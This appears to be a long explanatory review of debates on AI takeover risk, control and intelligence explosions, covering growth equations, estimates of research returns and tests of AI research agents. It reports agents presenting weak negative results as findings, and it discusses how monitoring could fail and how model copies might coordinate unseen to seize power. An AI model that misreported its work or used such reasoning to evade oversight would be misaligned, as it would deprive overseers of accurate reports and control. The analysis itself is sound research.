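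Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. In their view, this would lead to disaster only if capability gave AI great power and that power led to a loss of control. People who warn of this risk are usually pessimistic about preventing capable AI from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining power. They suggest giving AI systems access only to what they need for a task, monitoring them, and building in circuit breakers that stop them automatically when something goes wrong.

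They also object that intelligence is poorly defined, especially between species. The AI Futures Project responds with a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. This answers the objection about definitions, but not the separate claim that power is what matters.

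If people's abilities depend on their tools, AI should be compared with people who also have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that progress in AI can make both more capable.

Grace makes a similar argument about art. An AI system that made pictures on its own initiative would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. She expects the difference between an independent system and a person with a tool to matter most for quick, minor tasks. For example, someone good at mental arithmetic may spend less on groceries than someone who would have to get out a calculator, but anyone can take the time to do that for a large financial decision.

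### When the person slows the team down

The human partner may make the team worse, which is the weak point in this comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than accept the computer's suggestions. A commenter on Grace's essay expects it to happen generally, with people becoming a "third wheel" when AI systems improve themselves.

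If an AI makes 100 decisions at six seconds each, it finishes in ten minutes. If a person takes another minute to approve each decision, the task takes 110 minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extreme speed is irrelevant to most work, and that where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole. But in competition, finishing first can matter even if the task itself isn't urgent.

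They also concede that requiring a person to approve every decision usually fails, because the person either approves everything without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor with fewer safeguards. They instead want people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. That is a reasonable way to run a factory, but it leaves most of the decisions to the AI, which is then no longer much like a tool.

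The monitoring also has to work against the system itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring is valuable while AI is close to human level, but compares relying on it later to using ordinary computer security against a foreign intelligence agency. A determined government can get past a password that would stop most criminals. If both sides of a conflict use copies of the same model, human control also depends on whether the copies on the human side are trying to help.

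### Incentives to hand over authority

People might keep control by refusing to give it away. Grace sees distrust as a serious disadvantage for AI. An employer who can't tell what an AI system's goals are has a reason to prefer a person or a simpler program, even if the AI would do the job slightly better. Narayanan and Kapoor think the market will reinforce this caution, as it did with self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

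The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most careful ones. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised prediction software, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The project is most concerned about AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed AI contracts worth $800 million with four companies.

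These figures measure how fast people start using AI, not how fast they give it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. But someone who finds that the advice is nearly always right has less and less reason to check it, and a competitor who stops checking saves time. People could therefore give AI authority without anyone formally deciding to.

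The incentives are probably strongest in war, when a slow decision can mean defeat. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is a large omission in an argument about power. Their examples make a good case that regulators and customers can restrain a taxi company, but an army at war may consider its enemy a greater danger than its own software.

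AI systems could also gain authority by asking for it. Grace imagines very persuasive systems that have no property or votes and keep telling people that AIs are an oppressed minority. In her scenario, the main thing that stops them from winning is people's knowledge of what the systems would do with power.

### How much AI labour there is, and for whose ends

Grace also points out that the intelligence of a single system may matter less than how much thinking AI does in total. All the world's AI together probably couldn't take over if it were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but it probably could if it were as capable as a million present-day civilisations.

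Much of this labour would pose no threat, because it would go into the work that people wanted done. What matters for a takeover is

*L* × *g* × *o* × *p*,

where *L* is the total amount of AI labour, *g* is the share done by systems that pursue goals, *o* is the share of that which serves the systems' own goals, and *p* is the share of that which goes into seizing power. Suppose AI does the work of 100 million people, half of it by systems with goals. If 1% of that half serves the systems' own ends, and a tenth of this 1% goes into seizing power, the plot has the equivalent of 50,000 full-time workers, about half as many people as the Manhattan Project. If only 0.01% serves their own ends, it has 500.

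The share of AI work that serves AI's own ends could change suddenly. Employees have different motives, but ten thousand copies of one model may share the same flaw, so a single bad update could raise the share from almost nothing to nearly everything that model does. The copies would still have to coordinate without anyone noticing. Soldiers could overthrow most governments if they acted together, but coups are fairly rare and often fail, partly because plotters can't be sure who will support them. Identical copies might predict each other more easily, though people could reduce that advantage by using some copies to catch the rest.

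Grace thinks a long period in which AI did only a little of the world's thinking would probably prevent a sudden catastrophe, and would give people practice at stopping slower attempts to gain power. In her scenario, AI takes several decades to account for most of the world's cognitive labour. The change has been much faster in at least one kind of work. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and that work helps determine how quickly AI's overall share will grow.

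## How AI that does AI research could speed itself up

An AI system that writes code for an AI laboratory helps to build its own successor, which may then help to build the next one sooner. Better chips would also speed up this loop, but designing them and building factories for them takes years, while better algorithms get more out of the chips a company already has. The fastest form of the loop would therefore be a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives progress and the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. "Software" here covers everything except hardware, including training data and the tools around a finished model.

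A feedback loop doesn't have to lead to explosive growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. For AI research, the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate when AI research would speed itself up in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They imagine a computer that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need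 four and a half months. Progress fizzles out because each doubling takes longer than the last. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still if that pattern continues. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe technology in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

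dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ is how productive each researcher is.
- λ is at most 1 and reflects how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
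- β is above 0 and reflects how quickly the easy ideas run out. If β is 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers achieve a percentage growth rate about 30% lower than before.

Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how much computing power it has and how efficiently it uses it. If *C* is the computing power devoted to research, then L = CA. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

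(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β).

With *C* fixed, the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). It rises as *A* rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that

r = λ/β

is greater than 1. This ratio is the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles.

r is useful because people can estimate it before AI does any research. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to Epoch AI, people usually infer that if algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, the loop will accelerate once AI takes over the research.

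Ord instead uses r for the exponent of *A* after the substitution, which is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r are above 1 in the same cases, but their values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.1. He also notes that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence, because *A* measures efficiency. AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he sees the model as something of a lower bound.

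Suppose β = 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| r | λ | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 5.6 months | 42 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient, which takes three and a half years in the slowest case. If the first doubling took three weeks instead of three months, all three cases would reach ten doublings within a year, so at this stage the starting speed matters more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. The value of r matters more later, since the next ten doublings take 11 months at r = 1.2 and seven years at r = 0.8. Taken literally, the r = 1.2 case fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, which no real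 process could do.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

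The image recognition figure has the best data behind it, but its plausible range is still 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing the typical 28% annual improvement in algorithms by the about 7% annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

These figures mostly measure how much less computing power a task needs, and leave out new abilities. Eth and Davidson adjust for this and put the current value of r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. But researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing fast, and a software intelligence explosion would not have that growth. They therefore lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

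In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden start from the 1.4 for image recognition, double it to 2.8 to allow for new abilities, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware. They expect returns to get worse by about 2030, which lowers the figure to 1.2.

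Only the starting figure is a measurement, and it comes from image recognition. The adjustments are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1. For the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the final answer would have been almost exactly 1. They allow for a lot of error by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

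### Forethought's simulations

Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also give computing power for experiments a role of its own, so that labour and computing power each account for half of research progress. In each simulation, they draw four numbers at random from these ranges:

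| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is that a company that suddenly had 900 times as much labour would make progress eight times faster. Their equations give a speed-up of about 15. Having thirty times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, because they get in each other's way, and having each of them think thirty times faster multiplies that by another 5.5. A survey of five AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower number to be cautious, and because weaker AI systems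 would already have found some of the easiest improvements.

Their estimate of how far software is from its limits is even more speculative. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸ operations, while the brain uses about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They think better data and freedom from biological constraints could improve efficiency by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰. In the simulations, r falls steadily as software approaches its limit, so every explosion eventually slows down.

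In 57% of the simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress happens within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years' worth does. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to ChatGPT. A year's worth of progress here includes progress of all kinds, and Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from more computing power. To produce three years' worth of progress alone, software therefore has to improve as much as it recently did in six years.

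The forecast of three years of progress in one rests mainly on the initial speed-up rather than the feedback loop. At the median speed-up of eight, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall, even with no further acceleration. The loop matters more for ten years of progress in one, which typically requires returns to stay high for a long time and the limits to be far away.

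Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in their specific numbers. Holding computing power fixed probably makes the simulated progress too slow, since companies would keep buying chips. Other choices make it too fast, such as leaving out pauses to check that new systems are safe or legal. Davidson and Houlden also assume that trends stay smooth. If AI discovered a completely new way to build AI, or if current methods stopped working soon after the starting point, the outcome could be well outside their range.

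### Chips and money

AI could also help to design and pay for hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback. Progress in one research field helps others, and a richer economy can spend more on research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As with the r = 1.2 case, this can't literally happen, but it suggests that growth may become explosive even if the feedback within software research isn't strong enough by itself.

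Forethought has also given rough odds that each loop could keep progress accelerating without help from the others: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. However, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect the economic loops to be slower. Factories and data centres take time to build, and people can stop them. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

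### Can labour replace computing power?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments to run.

How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power puts a ceiling on research, however much labour there is. Davidson and Houlden's simulations set σ to 1.

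*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, which measures how easily computing power can replace labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing power is a good replacement for labour, the companies should have responded by buying far more of it per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

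But models also grew much larger over those years, so an experiment on a model close to the largest size became more expensive, even as each unit of computing power got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

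If the first estimate is right, an explosion requires only that r exceed 1. Under the second, it would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio they took from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't affect the results if it stayed constant, but a ratio that changed over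 time could make both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates wrong, especially the second.

Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort could be high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that models of AI-driven growth usually put σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily labour and capital replace each other in the wider economy. It uses a range from 0 to 0.83. If labour and computing power start out equally important, unlimited labour could raise total research effort by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is twofold if σ is 0.5, about fourfold if it is 0.67 and about thirtyfold if it is 0.83. Only the last is high enough to allow Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of eight.

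Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments of a given size. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And AI systems with plenty of time to think could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts, and stop each run as soon as the result is clear.

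The first of these doesn't help if only experiments at the largest scale are informative, because better software makes the largest possible model more capable without increasing the number of full-size experiments. But Davidson and Houlden point out that software has kept improving in recent years even though the number of such experiments hasn't grown much, because companies used their extra computing power to train bigger models.

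Cunningham and colleagues raise a different problem, based on work by Hans Gundlach and others. Training methods seem to have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. New algorithms may therefore bring their full benefit only when companies use them with more computing power. In the most extreme version of this argument, AI stops getting more capable soon after computing power stops growing, however good the algorithms become. That would make past progress a poor guide to what better software could achieve without more computing power.

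### Retraining

Training a leading model can take months, and a new idea may not help with research until someone has trained a model that uses it. This seems to set a minimum time for each round of self-improvement.

Companies can use efficiency gains to shorten training as well as to make models better. Suppose training takes two months and software becomes 30 times as efficient. A company could cut the run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model more capable. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions, don't require a new training run.

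To test how much training time slows progress, Davidson and Houlden required it to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. In a typical explosion, the pace doubles after about five doublings of software efficiency, so using one more doubling to shorten training raises this to six. The requirement hardly changed their results. But it assumes that training can keep getting shorter, and Ord expects very fast growth to end when the generation time, the length of one turn of the loop, can't shrink any further.

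### Bottlenecks outside the software

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might greatly speed up research on AI methods. But they think a better method changes little until someone builds a product with it, finds out where it fails, and persuades organisations to change how they work. They expect these steps to take decades.

This argument is stronger for AI's effects on the economy than for the loop itself. A laboratory can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. If the loop ran entirely inside a few companies, software could become a thousand times more efficient while economic growth looked normal.

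How much AI can speed up its own research depends partly on whether the abilities it needs can come only from experience in the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms from the broad abilities needed in most of the economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate soon, because a computer can check the results, as in mathematics. Broad abilities may require data that is slow to collect.

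Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stop until AI learned to improve the other process too.

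### AI agents at real research

The equation L = CA applies only if AI can do every part of the research. If AI does all the programming and still needs people to choose the questions, those people become more productive, but the number of people with good judgement still limits progress.

AI does well on research tasks with a score to improve. For example, agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on less well-defined tasks, the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for using the model, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers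 then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. They proposed directions similar to the human researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. They also finished early, having spent less than half of the $3,000.

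Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own way of answering the question, knew that AI had written the work. Narayanan and Kapoor are also among the study's authors. But when the team repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, in developers' own benchmark tests, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Benchmark tasks differ from the problems that come up in training a real model.

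These results suggest that the AI of mid-2026 couldn't do all the work of AI researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly rates every model in that family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. None of this evidence shows how long these limits will last. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic has compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such results, but they concern the kind of judgement that the agents answering open-ended questions lacked.

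### How strong the loop is now

Partial automation can also cause acceleration if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much is enough, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into a single scale. They multiplied three numbers: the returns to research, the index points that AI gains from more efficient software, and the increase in research effort from each extra point. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

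The estimate uses 1 for the returns to research, which assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Judging from past models, the second number is about 6.5. The third therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that a new model scoring one point higher than the last would have to make the laboratory's research about 15% more productive.

Recent gains seem to be smaller. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. For the loop to sustain itself, their productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop isn't strong enough yet.

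That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. One estimate they list, which counts every kind of software improvement, is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the returns to research would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% that the survey implies. The loop also seems to be getting stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

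## Whether early measurements can reveal the coming speed

If the feedback loop in AI research is getting stronger, measuring it now might show how fast AI will eventually improve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that how much such a measurement can show depends on the form of the growth equation. In the equation economists use, the efficiency of AI software reaches infinity at a finite date when r, the returns to research, is above 1, and growth slows down when r is below 1. An accurate measurement of r would then be enough to tell which to expect. Under other reasonable models, Ord argues, the outcome is much less certain.

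### Growth that is faster than exponential

A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate stays constant, as savings do at 5% interest. If the growth rate keeps rising without limit, the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential curve. It may even reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects real AI to do this. A singularity in a model means only that the model must stop being accurate before that date, though it could fit well until then.

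In the economists' equation, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. To find out whether this holds more generally, Ord lets the speed of improvement be any function of AI's current capability, dA/dt = f(A). Gaining a small amount dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

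If this total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. If it is infinite, A never gets there, however fast it grows.

The equation dA/dt = A log A falls between exponential growth and a singularity. The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. But the integral is infinite, and the solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t).

If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A reaches about 523 after one year, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it is finite at every date.

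AI research could follow this equation if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises slowly, in proportion to log A, as the others' work accumulates. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers it a narrow possibility, because growth would slow to a different form if ideas became even slightly harder to find. He would treat it as a minor case if improvement were really continuous.

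### Why the generation time matters

Improvement comes in steps, because an AI system can't help to build its successor until it exists itself. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People barely notice such short steps, but a step in AI research can take months or years.

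Ord calls the time for one turn the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of turns fit in before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by then.

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity after one year. If the improvement instead arrives once a year, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. That is still faster than exponential growth, but there is no singularity.

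Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, a singularity requires two things:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- A must eventually pass every finite level if the loop keeps turning, even if each turn adds less than the one before.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the turns add up to about 101 years, and A reaches infinity within that time even if the nth turn adds only 1/n. Whether there is a singularity therefore depends mostly on how quickly the turns get shorter.

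In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI did all the research needed to keep computing speed doubling, as it had been about every two years. Each doubling would also double the AI's research speed, so the next would take half as long. The doublings would take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and infinitely many would finish within four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of computers could still finish in a finite time with a weaker speed-up. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, they take about 3.3 years in total, but if it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

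Solomonoff's example leaves out the time it takes to make faster chips and the growing amounts of labour and money they have required. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings take 46½ months and each later one takes a month. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, rather than infinitely fast as in his example. Their speed then increases 4,096-fold every year, so growth can still be very fast without a singularity.

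A different model gives a similar result. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a fixed delay between finding an improvement and putting it to use. Any such delay prevents a singularity, however high r is. With a delay of three months and r at about 1.39, log A eventually doubles roughly every 6.4 months. At that pace, software a thousand times better than at the start becomes a million times better about six months later, and a trillion times better six months after that.

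Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. AI can rewrite some of the tools around a model in seconds, but he expects these quick loops to run out of improvements unless the model itself gets better.

### The likely phases of an explosion

If the generation time has a minimum and each turn improves A by the same proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases:

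1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, so each turn gets shorter. The growth rate rises, and growth is faster than exponential.
3. The turns can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The ceiling could be far below the highest intelligence that is physically possible. Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits that other designs don't, and some skills may need data that nobody can collect quickly. An intelligence explosion might also stall because of weaknesses in the AI that started it.

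The speed is hardest to predict in the second phase. Growth rates are visibly rising, but the rate at which they will settle depends on how short the turns can get, which nobody has seen yet. The same early record is compatible with a minimum turn length of six months or one month. If each turn doubles A, a six-month minimum means fourfold growth a year, while a one-month minimum means the 4,096-fold growth of the adjusted Solomonoff example.

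Even the mildest version could be dangerous. If AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

### What a finite record can show

Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the economists' equation, rising growth rates like these lead to a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite.

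Ord argues more generally that whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future relationship between A and its speed of improvement. Growth can be slow over one stretch and faster later, or the reverse. So unless someone already knows the form of the equation, measurements over a finite period can't confirm or rule out an explosion. Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion and weakening returns as some evidence against it.

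Near the threshold, a tiny difference in the growth equation can also determine whether growth ever reaches infinity. If A starts at 10, dA/dt = A log A gives 523 after a year and dA/dt = A (log A)^1.01 gives 569, a difference of 9%. Only the second ever reaches infinity, after about 99 years. Measurements of AI progress are much too rough to tell such curves apart. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates of r from three subfields of AI, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values both above and below 1.

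Part of this difficulty comes from asking about infinity, which real AI will never reach. Two curves that differ only after 99 years are the same in practice, and Ord concedes that his mathematical categories may matter less in a finite world. A more useful question is whether an observer could recognise an acceleration early enough to respond.

Li and colleagues worked this out for an observer with unrealistically good information. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. The observer sees every improvement, knows their initial rate, and must decide whether that rate is constant or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In the accelerating case, r is about 1.39 and capability initially doubles about every 4.5 months.

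| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed to decide | Average months until then | Average months left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twofold | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

If progress consists of many small improvements, an observer soon has enough of them to see the pattern, with most of the time still left, but if it consists of a few big ones, the pattern becomes clear only when it is almost too late to act on it. Waiting for certainty could also be a bad policy. If each improvement doubles capability, a response that takes a year has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if it starts while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double, and in this example capability is already doubling faster than that when the observer starts watching.

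Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Since their result about delays rules out a real singularity, the last column is best read as the time left before progress becomes extremely fast. Real observers are in most respects worse off than the imaginary one, because they see published papers and new models, often months late, and don't know when any acceleration began. But they may have other information, such as what AI researchers say.

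A curve that fits past data well can also fail to predict the future. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve with a singularity to two thousand years of world population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks ago. Population growth had begun to slow within a decade or so of the prediction.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

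Researchers also have to decide what A measures, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and explosive on another. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so it is equally correct to describe a program that gains 100 points a year as improving linearly in rating or exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent, which grow by about 78% a year.

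Taking logarithms can turn growth that is faster than exponential into ordinary exponential growth, but it can't remove a singularity, because if A reaches infinity at some date, so does log A. Ord finds that whether a singularity appears therefore doesn't depend on which of the two scales researchers use.

Other changes of scale do remove singularities. An AI system that makes one mistake in every 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and at one mistake in every 1,000 it is 99.9% reliable. If the average number of tasks between mistakes went to infinity, reliability would reach 100%. Similarly, physicists took decades to establish that the singularity in their equations at the edge of a black hole came only from the choice of coordinates.

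The time horizon calculated by the research organisation METR, a widely used measure of AI progress, is the length of task that AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord thinks it behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. A small gain in reliability can produce a large gain in the length of task that AI can finish without a mistake, so AI's abilities may not be accelerating even though the horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about three since 2024. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that AI performed perfectly on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests. The AI might still be uncreative, need far more examples than a person, or be unable to keep learning on the job.

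### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language model researchers have already argued at length about whether sudden jumps in ability come from the models or from the scale used to measure them. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones suddenly have. On a multi-step reasoning task, for instance, models up to a certain size might do no better than chance, while slightly larger ones did much better, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Many people concluded that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

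In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose a model has to get ten digits right to earn any credit. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 11%, then 35%, then 60%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the ability improves gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a model passes a test if its underlying ability exceeds a threshold, so the result jumps from fail to pass however smoothly the ability grows.

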